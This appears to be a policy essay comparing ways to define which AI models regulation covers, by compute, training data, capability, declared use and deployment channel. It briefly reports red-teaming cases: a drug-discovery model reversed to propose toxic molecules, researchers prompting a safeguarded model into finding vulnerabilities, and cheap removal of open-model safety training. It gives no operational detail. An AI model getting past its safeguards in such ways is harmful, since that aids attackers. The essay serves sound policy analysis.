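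Congress confirmed part of this boundary in 2016, when it excluded software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device, as long as the software is unrelated to disease. Companies have since tested which features they can describe as wellness tools. In July 2025 the FDA warned Whoop, a maker of fitness bands, that its blood-pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. Whoop had called the feature a wellness tool, but the FDA answered that estimating blood pressure is inherently connected with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance so that some products that estimate blood pressure can count as wellness products if their makers meet certain conditions. The agency had changed its view of what a company could say about the sensor, although the sensor had not become any safer in those six months.

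Declared purpose works fairly well for regulating medical devices because companies have to make claims to sell them. A firm that wants hospitals to buy its apnoea detector has to tell them that it detects apnoea, and that claim gives the FDA evidence of the product's intended use. Declared purpose works less well for chatbots that can help make nerve agents, because no company has a commercial reason to advertise that help and a terrorist can discover it without an advertisement.

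Device law also leaves a gap that other institutions fill. A doctor may use a device for a purpose its maker never claimed, because the FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. But the doctor can lose their licence, the patient can complain and the insurer will ask questions, whereas someone misusing an AI model in secret faces none of these checks.

### The case for regulating use

Many people in the AI industry would like regulators to regulate AI by its use alone. Perault's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues for this in some detail. The firm invests in AI start-ups and would benefit from lighter rules on building models. But people without that interest hold similar views. Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* names Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton advocate of resilience, among them.

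The argument starts from the premise that harm depends on context. Someone can use a hammer to build a house or to injure a person, so legislators punish the assault and don't regulate how hammers are designed. Perault adds that the early internet flourished under the same approach, since no law burdened the technical protocols behind websites and email. The programmer Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), similarly writes that a model's creator can no more guarantee harmless use than the maker of a web browser or calculator can. He would regulate AI in health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

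The harm most AI can do depends on how it is used. A program that summarises CVs can deprive someone of a job when a recruiter uses it, but do no harm in a history seminar. But legislators tend to control the tool itself when one misuse could do enormous harm. American laboratories must register with the government before they may hold the most dangerous pathogens, and the export limits on fast computers depended partly on the machine's speed.

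Context also helps a regulator only if the regulator can see it. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may type the same question about a virus, and the terrorist will hide the only thing that distinguishes them. Guessing at people's aims from their questions works badly when attackers are rare. Suppose one in a million people who ask a model about virology is planning an attack. A filter catches 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The chance that a flagged person is an attacker is then

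$$\frac{0.99 \times 1}{0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 999{,}999} \approx 0.0001$$

or about one in ten thousand. The inputs are invented, but any realistic figures would leave investigators with a long list of innocent scientists. A company might accept this if flagged users merely had to answer some questions. A prosecutor could do very little with it.

Perault also assumes that existing law already covers harmful conduct. Fraud, discrimination and murder are illegal whether or not the offender used AI. He would rather train prosecutors and pay for enforcement than write new rules for developers. But the European Commission calls existing legislation insufficient for the specific challenges of AI, though its main example is the difficulty of finding out why a system made a decision rather than of catching terrorists.

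Existing law deters someone when the expected punishment exceeds the expected gain. If $p$ is the chance of being caught, $S$ the cost of the penalty to the offender and $b$ the gain from the crime, this requires

$$pS > b$$

A fraudster who expects to make $10,000 and has a one-in-five chance of being caught will reconsider if the penalty is worse than losing $50,000. No penalty is large enough to deter an attacker who expects to die. Police can still make an arrest before the attack, since possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon is a crime in the United States. But they have to learn of the plan first, and nobody is alerted when an attacker uses a model on their own computer.

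Irreversible harm weakens this premise further. If a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan, a court can order compensation and the bank can reconsider. After an engineered epidemic, a conviction may satisfy the public's sense of justice, but it can't bring back the dead. A rule that applies only after harm occurs therefore suits frequent, moderate injuries, where companies can learn from each case, much better than it suits a single catastrophe.

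The remaining premise is that regulating use leaves research free. Perault worries that rules on development will favour large companies, which can afford dozens of lawyers. Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that nobody can make a general-purpose device incapable of harm, so the only way to ensure that people can't misuse a model is to stop them from using it directly and offer them a tightly controlled service instead. He also warns that the effects of such laws may be impossible to undo.

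Howard is right that a guarantee against misuse would require drastic restrictions, but supporters of an adaptation buffer want only a delay, which requires much less. His point about irreversibility also applies to the models, because nobody can withdraw published weights. Legislators can repeal or postpone a law, as the EU did in 2026, although a start-up that closed in the meantime may not reopen. If free research includes releasing any model, whatever its abilities, malicious users benefit too, without having to declare anything.

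Even some sceptics of new rules accept exceptions to the position. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) says he would by default apply existing law to AI within each industry, but he supports requiring developers to secure their training systems and report serious incidents. He also asks how a court would separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the company using it. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that regulating either models or uses may miss the most distinctive risks of frontier AI. It recommends regulating large developers as companies, much as American law treats insurers and banks.

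### A drug-discovery model with its aim reversed

The hardest example for declared purpose is the nerve-agent experiment that Moulange and colleagues describe. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues ran it at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company whose model normally steered away from toxic molecules. According to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), the company had been invited to speak at a conference about the misuse of such software. Working with outside security experts, the team reversed the model to seek toxic molecules. Within six hours, it had proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, as Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* recounts.

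The software's declared purpose was drug discovery, and the deployer was a drug company. A regulator who checked either would have found nothing unusual before, during or after those six hours. Only the researchers' aim had changed, and even that was lawful, because they wanted to warn people about the danger. A criminal doing the same thing would have left much the same computer record. An official could in principle have distinguished the researchers from the criminal by their aims, but only by learning what each planned to do next.

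King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports the researchers' warning that drug companies should be more alert to the risk of repurposing. This is sensible advice for an honest company, but it won't stop a dishonest company or an employee who copies an honest company's software.

The example is limited evidence of danger. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) calls the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarks that the world already has enough chemical weapons. Somebody also has to obtain materials and make a predicted molecule before it can be used as a weapon, and existing controls on chemicals apply at that stage. Advocates of regulating use could fairly argue that this gives the law another chance to intervene. That argument is weaker for hacking, where the model's output may be the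 finished weapon.

### Identifiable deployers and covert users

A use-based rule is easiest to administer when the deployer is an established organisation that regulators can identify and locate. An employer that ranks applicants with AI keeps records, and a rejected applicant has a reason to complain. A hospital has licensed staff and patients who can sue. If either makes a mistake, an inspector can examine what happened and require a correction before the next case. A use-based rule is also more stable than a compute threshold, because ranking applicants is the same use whether the software runs in a data centre or on a phone.

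Covert misuse has none of these advantages. A person who wants a weapon won't register as a deployer, and anyone can enter a false purpose on a form, just as McFadden's packets of stimulants were labelled "not for human consumption". The AI Act also exempts systems that people develop and use solely for scientific research. This is reasonable for universities, but people could exploit it by pretending to belong to one. Identity checks would make lying harder, but they work only where a company controls access to the model.

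A developer who evades an intended-use rule through careful wording leaves documents that a regulator can compare, but a user who evades it with an open-weight model leaves no such record. Detecting evasion matters most for a control meant to stop a lone terrorist, so intended use fails as a boundary for that purpose. It can still help a prosecutor punish the attacker and spare the vaccine researcher, provided that the police catch the attacker in time.

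### Adding uses to the list

Use-based rules tend to be broad from the start. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* discusses the idea that regulating by use or risk sounds friendlier to business than regulating the technology but often covers far more. A compute threshold of $10^{26}$ operations affects a small number of developers, while a rule on AI in hiring can affect every employer that buys the software.

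But further growth is usually easy to see. To ban abusive sexual images, the Parliament and the Council had to pass a law in public, and they included exceptions for medical treatment and for people who consent. Critics can also get an overbroad definition changed. In 2026 the legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component because the old wording risked extending the high-risk category further than the risks justified. An AI feature that only makes a product more convenient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger somebody. Opponents of a compute threshold get no such chance to debate it when ordinary models grow past it.

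Interpretation can also change what the high-risk category covers, though less visibly. The Commission's draft guidelines contain more than 130 pages of examples, and WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) concludes from them that the Commission intends to apply the category broadly. Each example may be a fair reading of the Act, but together they can determine how it treats products that the legislators never discussed.

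Officials can also expand a rule by inferring intentions that nobody declared. In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes by arguing that their makers intended nicotine to affect the body, although the makers did not advertise this. The Supreme Court rejected the claim 5–4 in 2000, and Congress did not give the agency the power until 2009. An AI regulator who could infer a forbidden purpose from foreseeable misuse would have even more room to expand a rule, since almost every general-purpose model has some foreseeable misuse. The European ban on abusive images limits this risk by naming the prohibited output and exempting developers who have taken adequate precautions.

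## Deployment channel

Identity checks work only where a company controls access to its model, so their use depends on the deployment channel, which is how the model reaches people. A developer can keep a model for use inside the company, offer it to vetted customers, run it as a public service with safeguards, or publish the weights for anyone to download. A rule based on channel restricts some of these options without restricting what the developer may build.

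### What a developer can still undo

The channels differ most in what a developer can do after discovering a mistake. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, slow down heavy users, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or retire the model. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer has none of these powers over that copy.

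| Channel | What the developer can monitor | What it can patch | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside the developer | All use, if it keeps logs | Everything, at once | Everything, unless someone has stolen the weights |
| Vetted access to a hosted model | Requests from customers whose identity it has checked | Everything, at once | One customer's access or everyone's |
| Public service with safeguards | Requests from accounts that may be false | Everything, at once | One account's access or everyone's |
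| Downloadable weights | Nothing on other people's machines | Only copies whose owners install the new version | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

Even a hosted model is only partly reversible, because shutting it down doesn't take back the answers it has already given.

The American directive of June 2026, which made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide, showed how quickly a developer can withdraw and restore a hosted model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the directive to a finding by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted the public model, Fable 5, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June and complied the same day. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers.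 The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also stopped more harmless programming requests. Anthropic could not have switched off Fable 5 or added the classifier if people had been running the model on their own computers.

It is less clear that the withdrawal prevented any harm. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers could check it by giving those models the same task. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) criticizes the government's letter for giving no details of the danger, and argues that recalling models over such a narrow flaw would stop nearly every new launch in the industry. Anthropic accepts, however,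 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. A drawback of a channel that makes mistakes easy to correct is that officials can easily use it to shut a model down on thin evidence.

### One model in two versions

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. The two cost the same and share the same training compute and training data. A test that bypassed the safeguards would show the same abilities in both, so the boundary depends entirely on who gets which version.

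Fable's safeguards often send a flagged question to a different model instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, in most applications flagged cybersecurity questions go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. Anthropic also keeps users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. It sets the classifiers to catch many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still hasn't reached the most dangerous abilities.

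Most customers lose little from the safeguards. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that, when the first version of Fable came out, Anthropic expected them to trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The safeguards mainly hinder people whose ordinary work resembles an attack, such as virologists and security testers.

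This arrangement works only as long as the safeguards do. Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. Until the company noticed and fixed the flaw, anyone who knew the technique would in effect have Mythos. A law that let developers sell dangerous models with safeguards would therefore need a standard for how well the safeguards must resist attack.

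### Who counts as vetted

Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has sorted security professionals into three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
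| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing attack code | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a redacted contract, report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier.

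Officials could check most of this evidence, which makes vetted access easier to administer than a rule about how someone intends to use a model. But the evidence only confirms applicants' identities and that they do security work, not that they will never misuse the model. Some of it also rests on trust, since organisations vouch for their own security measures, including background checks.

An approved security firm could make the list meaningless by reselling access, so Anthropic requires separate approval for work done for clients. Clients of a firm with this approval may receive finished work that its staff have reviewed, but they can't send instructions to the model or see its raw output.

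Slightly earlier, OpenAI had moved towards vetting users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company was focusing less on restricting what models could do and more on verifying who used them, and that it planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. By May it had three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a known software flaw. When asked for code that exploits the flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused or offered a harmless way to check for it. The same model wrote the code for a verified defender, along with a vulnerable program to test it on. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, would also run the attack against a live server.

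OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to make it much better at hacking. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, dated 5 November 2026, describes its successor as more capable at finding and fixing vulnerabilities. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI is initially offering the new model to only a small number of approved customers. A law requiring vetted access would have to specify whether it covered extra skill, fewer refusals or both. It would also need a common standard for vetting, since an impostor rejected by one company can apply to another.

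Developers can separate access by hazard. In June, Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version of Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards on. A vaccine laboratory would therefore get the help it needed without also getting help with hacking.

Managed access to biological design tools is patchier, because most academic developers publish their weights. The developers of ESM3, the protein model trained without viral proteins, published its smallest version and offered the larger ones through an online service. In November 2024, Google DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to. It gives the weights only to academics who apply and agree not to use them commercially. The ban on commercial use protects a business as much as the public. Approved academics run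 the model on their own computers, so DeepMind can't see what they do with it.

Vetting people for a download is a much weaker control than vetting them for a hosted service. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied. Within about a week somebody had posted them online, where people could download them without Meta's approval.

### How law has treated the channels

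The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, because anyone can inspect the weights. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The licence must let people use, change and share the model freely, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk. The Act requires the same risk assessment for these most capable models whether or not their weights are public, but it doesn't ban publishing the weights.

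The export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 did the reverse. It would have required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but it exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since restricting them would have achieved little, so the boundary would have risen automatically as open models improved. But a company could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its weights, which is the least reversible way to release a model. Few companies would give away such an expensive asset to avoid applying for a licence, so the loophole would have mattered mostly for developers who already favoured openness. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

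The exemption matched advice in a July 2024 report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. As Toh and Jain summarise it, the agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor them and act if they became more dangerous. The Trump administration went further and encouraged open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Commerce Department's testing unit has evaluated Chinese open models, but this year officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports. The government has therefore given less support to monitoring open weights than to leaving them unrestricted.

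The government's most drastic restriction so far, the June directive, applied to a hosted model. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the directive covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig calls this an escalation in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A nationality check would be a poor way to separate attackers from defenders, because it would let in an American criminal and shut out a Canadian hospital's security team.

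### The case for publishing weights

Open weights have benefits that a hosted service can't fully replace. Toh and Jain would keep the most capable models closed, but they acknowledge that open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages, reproduce research and audit the model without the developer's permission. For example, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further to test whether filtered-out biology would come back, and outside researchers can freely run such a test only on a model whose weights they have. Open weights also help new firms compete and make everyone less dependent on a few suppliers.

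Defenders have another reason to want open weights, which is that nobody else can switch them off. During the June dispute, security teams lost Mythos 5 overnight. Fortune (2026) reports that the first letter easing the restrictions, two weeks later, restored access only for a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners at the end of the month. A foreign bank running an open model on its own machines would have kept its access throughout.

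Safeguards that come with open weights are easy to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the published model is therefore weak evidence about the versions other people will make from it. Customers have also removed protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning service, but the provider can notice and stop them. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is more durable, though further training weakens this protection too.

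The main argument for delay is that a company can publish a closed model later but can't take back an open one. Suppose waiting $T$ months would reveal whether a model is dangerous, publishing it brings benefits worth $b$ a month, and there is a probability $q$ that it would cause extra harm $D$. Waiting is then worthwhile if

$$qD > bT$$

$D$ includes only harm that people couldn't have done with models already available. For a model that matches one people can already download, $D$ is close to zero and there is little reason to wait. For the first model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, $D$ could be enormous, and even a small $q$ would justify many months of lost benefits. This supports temporarily restricting a few releases, but not closing off open models in general.

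### How much time the lag buys

A channel control on closed models only delays access until someone releases an equivalent open-weight model. In October 2025, Epoch AI used an index of many benchmarks to estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had used a different method and estimated a gap of about a year. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 estimate of a few months at most is consistent with the shorter figure. The lag may be longer for a particular hazardous ability, as Kimi 2.5's weaker results on finding vulnerabilities suggest.

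A three-month lag is short for the work that has to be done in the adaptation buffer. If defenders need a year on average to install their protections, and the time is exponentially distributed, only $1 - e^{-0.25}$, or 22 per cent, will finish within three months. With a one-year lag, 63 per cent would finish. Work on some defences can start earlier, when people first foresee the capability, but defenders can't repair a specific flaw until a model has found it.

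The lag depends on the first developer willing to publish, not on the average one. Imagine five developers that would each take 15 months on average to match a closed model and would then publish their own. If their progress is independent and exponentially distributed, the expected wait for the first is

$$\frac{15}{5} = 3 \text{ months}$$

Persuading three of the developers to hold back would lengthen the time defenders have to seven and a half months, and 46 per cent of defenders would then finish in time. In reality developers learn from one another, so the gain might be smaller. Still, an agreement among the few companies close to the frontier could give defenders more time than stricter vetting by any one of them.

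Toner has found that many people who call for nonproliferation really want something like a one- or two-year delay before new abilities appear in open models. Because open models lag closed ones by a few months, no country could achieve that delay by regulating only its own developers. The best open-weight models now come from China, so the delay would require Chinese cooperation.

### Ways around a channel control

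An attacker's simplest route is to wait for a foreign release and download it. Stealing a model's weights is faster but harder. If a thief stole Mythos's weights, Anthropic could no longer monitor how that copy was used, so a channel control has to include the developer's own security as well as checks on customers.

A competitor can also distil a model through its public service. According to VKTR, Fable's safeguards redirect some requests that look like distillation attempts. The safeguards should also make a distilled copy less dangerous, because an older model would give most of the sensitive cyber and biology answers the copy could learn from. But a competitor could still copy Fable's skill at ordinary programming, much of which is useful for hacking.

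False identities are a particular problem for services with many users. Proposals for customer checks on AI began with the firms that rent out computers for training, whose large customers are few and easy to identify. A service that answers requests has millions of small customers, and many of the requests come from other software. An attacker can spread a project over dozens of accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting a model in use and found that companies already sell the technology behind fifteen. But he judged that these methods work only with a cooperative provider and users of low or medium skill, and that none is adequate against a capable state running its own models. The ratings are mostly his alone, though a second rater agreed closely on a sample of seven.

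Vetting could still be a serious obstacle for a lone terrorist. Someone who needs certified colleagues, a year-old company and a client reference to get the strongest tools will probably look for a model that is easier to access. Whether this reduces the risk depends on how capable that model is.

### Use inside the developer

A rule about release does not cover a model that the developer never releases. The company can monitor and withdraw such a model more easily than a released one, but outsiders may not know that it exists. Employees could misuse it, or someone could steal it. A strict control on release might also encourage a company to keep its strongest model in-house for longer while using it to build the next one.

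California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. It applies to developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold, whether or not they have released it. Large developers in this group must explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of those risks every three months, or on another agreed schedule. Officials can learn from the summary that a company has assessed these risks, but they depend on the company's account of what it found.

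The EU's position is less certain. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which may be before release. But most duties for general-purpose models start when a company places a model on the market. The Act's preamble also leaves out models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a company's next chatbot is arguably essential to a product, but a developer could argue the opposite. Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds only narrow exceptions for AI systems used internally, but he says nobody has worked out how the duties would apply while such a model is running.

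### A visible line and a discretionary one

Few facts about a model are easier to observe than whether its weights are public, since a regulator or journalist can visit the download page. This criterion is also hard to game, although a company could call a download restricted while approving everyone who asks. A ban on publishing the weights of a specified kind of model would therefore be clear, even if foreign developers ignored it.

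The line around vetted users is much less stable. Anthropic started with about 50 partners in April 2026 and announced about 150 more in June. The same month, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from limiting such a model to a handful of organisations to selling a version to the public in less than three months. Individual bug hunters with photo identification can now apply for the lowest tier of vetted access. This growth doesn't necessarily mean the control has eroded, since safeguards improved in the meantime and a temporary control ought to loosen as defenders repair their systems and rivals catch up. But Anthropic also earns money from every customer it admits, and outsiders can't easily tell which of these reasons mattered most.

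Discretion can narrow the list just as fast. Anthropic reserves the right to restrict or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and the June directive removed every customer in an evening. The Commerce Secretary lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to steps such as proactively detecting security risks, according to a letter described by DW. Because these conditions were negotiated with one company, a competitor could not have read them beforehand as criteria.

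Vetting could also spread to models that pose little danger. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access, with anonymous use only for deliberately limited educational models. Researchers and businesses using stronger models might have to register and have their use recorded, even below the frontier. A model's tier would depend on its highest score on any of several scales, so adding a scale could tighten access but never loosen it. To keep the control narrow, a legislature could require vetting only for named hazards and make each requirement expire once comparable weights are free to download. It could also guarantee applicants written reasons, a deadline for decisions and an appeal, safeguards that the judge in the Bernstein case found missing from the encryption rules.

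## Where the criteria disagree, and rules that combine them

Suppose a university trains a genome model with $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly what a model with 37 billion parameters would need to train on as much DNA as Evo 2 did. That is a fiftieth of California's compute threshold, but twenty times the threshold for biological models in President Biden's 2023 order. A law that used only California's compute threshold would not cover this model, but a law based on training data would.

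The table below applies a simple version of each criterion to this model and five others:

- The compute rule covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.
- The data rule covers models trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations, mostly on biological sequences.
- The capability rule covers models that, with their safeguards switched off, could substantially help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack.
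- The use rule covers models whose developer or deployer declares a use that the law lists as high-risk.
- The channel rule covers models that people can use without vetting, through a public service or a download.

| Model | Compute | Data | Capability | Use | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome model, $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, published weights | No | Yes | Only if the tests include pathogen design | No | Yes |
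| Small model distilled from a frontier one, published weights | No | No | Yes, if it kept the ability | No | Yes |
| Old open-weight model with new agent software | No | No | Perhaps, if someone tests it again | Depends on who runs it | Yes, but too late |
| Frontier model that only its developer uses | Yes | No | Yes, if someone tests it | No | No |
| One frontier model in a public and a vetted version | Both | Neither | Both | Neither | Public version only |
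| Harmless video generator, $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, public service | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

The compute rule doesn't cover the genome model because a specialised model can learn a great deal of biology with far less computation than a general one. A capability test could show whether the genome model is dangerous, but only if it measures what an expert could design with the model. Questions that a novice might ask a chatbot would reveal nothing about a model that reads and writes DNA.

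The compute rule doesn't cover the distilled model because its developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train its teacher. The channel rule covers it, but it also covers every harmless small model that has been published. Only the capability rule depends on what the model learned from its teacher, but a regulator that uses compute to decide which models to test will never test this one.

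The old open-weight model has gained abilities without any change to its weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could ignore this problem while bigger training runs were the main source of progress, because they could track the chips and energy and roughly predict how capable the next model would be. New agent software needs neither a training run nor the original developer's help. The programmer who wrote it may be the only person a regulator can still influence, and may never have trained a model.

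The model that only its developer uses is a problem mainly for the channel rule, since there is no release to regulate. For the model in two versions, like Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, whether to test with the safeguards on or off depends on the duty that follows. If developers must protect the weights from theft, the safeguards should be off, because a thief could run the model without them. If developers must vet their customers, a public version whose safeguards hold up under attack could reasonably be exempt.

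The compute and channel rules cover the video generator by mistake, which matters much more if the law requires a licence than if it only requires tests.

### Either or both

Legislators can combine two criteria by covering models that meet either of them, or only models that meet both. Suppose each criterion catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly covers 10 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A law that covers models meeting either criterion catches

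$$1 - 0.2^2 = 96\%$$

of the dangerous models, but wrongly covers $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19 per cent, of the harmless ones. A law that requires both catches only $0.8^2$, or 64 per cent, of the dangerous models but wrongly covers just 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In practice the errors often go together. A distilled model is cheap for the same reason that it uses little compute, so adding training cost as an alternative to compute would catch few extra models.

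California tried both approaches in SB 1047, its vetoed 2024 bill. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares two versions. The early draft covered a model that met either the compute threshold or a test of expected performance, which guarded against missing efficient models. The final version dropped the performance test and covered a model only if it crossed the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, so that the bill would not cover cheap models.

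The $100 million condition would have made no difference at first, because $10^{26}$ operations already cost more than that. But as computing became cheaper, the law would have stopped covering models well above the compute threshold, including some with dangerous abilities. A state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost figure to keep those models covered.

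### A filter followed by tests

A legislature can also use one criterion to trigger another, for example by requiring tests only for models trained above a compute threshold. The regulator still restricts only models that meet both criteria, but it doesn't have to measure both for every model.

Suppose developers build 200 models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. Eight of the dangerous models and 30 of the harmless ones exceed a compute threshold and are sent for testing. The tests correctly flag 90 per cent of the dangerous models tested and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

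| | Compute filter, then tests | Test every model |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 38 | 200 |
| Dangerous models caught | $8 \times 0.9 = 7.2$ | $10 \times 0.9 = 9$ |
| Dangerous models missed | 2.8 | 1 |
| Harmless models wrongly flagged | $30 \times 0.05 = 1.5$ | $190 \times 0.05 = 9.5$ |
| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | 83% | 49% |

The filter avoids 81 per cent of the tests and most of the false alarms. Testing the other 162 models would find 1.8 more dangerous ones on average, or one for every 90 tests. The extra tests would be well worth running if each were a set of questions that a computer could mark overnight, but impossible if each were a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which took eight weeks.

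Better tests can't make up for a poor filter. Even perfect tests would catch only 8 of the 10 dangerous models, because nobody would test the other two. As training methods improve, more dangerous models will fall below a fixed threshold. If the filter sent only 4 of the 10 for testing, the tests would catch 3.6 on average. The regulator might not notice the decline, because its tests would still work as well as before on the models it examined.

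To find the dangerous models that the filter missed, the regulator could test a random sample of the models below the threshold. But if 2 of 162 models are dangerous, ten random tests would have only about a 12% chance of finding either one. A tip from a researcher who had seen a small model do something alarming would be far more useful. A filter therefore also needs a way to include models below the threshold that outsiders have reason to suspect.

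### Europe's presumption

The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, but it also lets the European Commission designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the factors the Act lists for the Commission to consider include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost and energy used in training, test results, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

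This combination addresses errors in both directions. The developer of the video generator could try to rebut the presumption, and the panel could alert the Commission to the distilled model. Because the developer must justify an exemption, the regulator doesn't have to prove that each large model is dangerous.

A long list of factors is also harder to game than a single number. A developer that reduces its compute to stay below $10^{25}$ may still have a large dataset, strong test results and thousands of customers. But the Act doesn't specify how much weight each factor carries, so a developer can't calculate in advance whether its model will be designated. The Commission could also gradually designate more models without any change to the law.

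The bigger problem for a narrow control is that the Act is meant for frontier models. Once the frontier has moved far ahead, the developer of a model that can guide a novice through making a virus could rebut the presumption by showing that the model is much weaker than frontier models, although the virus would be just as deadly. The number of business users is also a poor measure of the risk of misuse, since a terrorist needs only one copy of the model.

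### Revenue and tiers

California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold for the model with a revenue threshold for its developer. The Center for Data Innovation puts the revenue threshold for the strictest duties at $500 million. A start-up that crosses only the compute threshold has lighter duties.

Revenue is easy to check, because companies already report it to investors and tax authorities. It also shows roughly who can afford lawyers and auditors, but it doesn't measure danger. A laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before selling anything, and it would then face lighter rules than a less advanced competitor with many customers. Requiring both conditions keeps the law narrow but misses such a laboratory.

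*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out SB 53, lists design choices that California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover.

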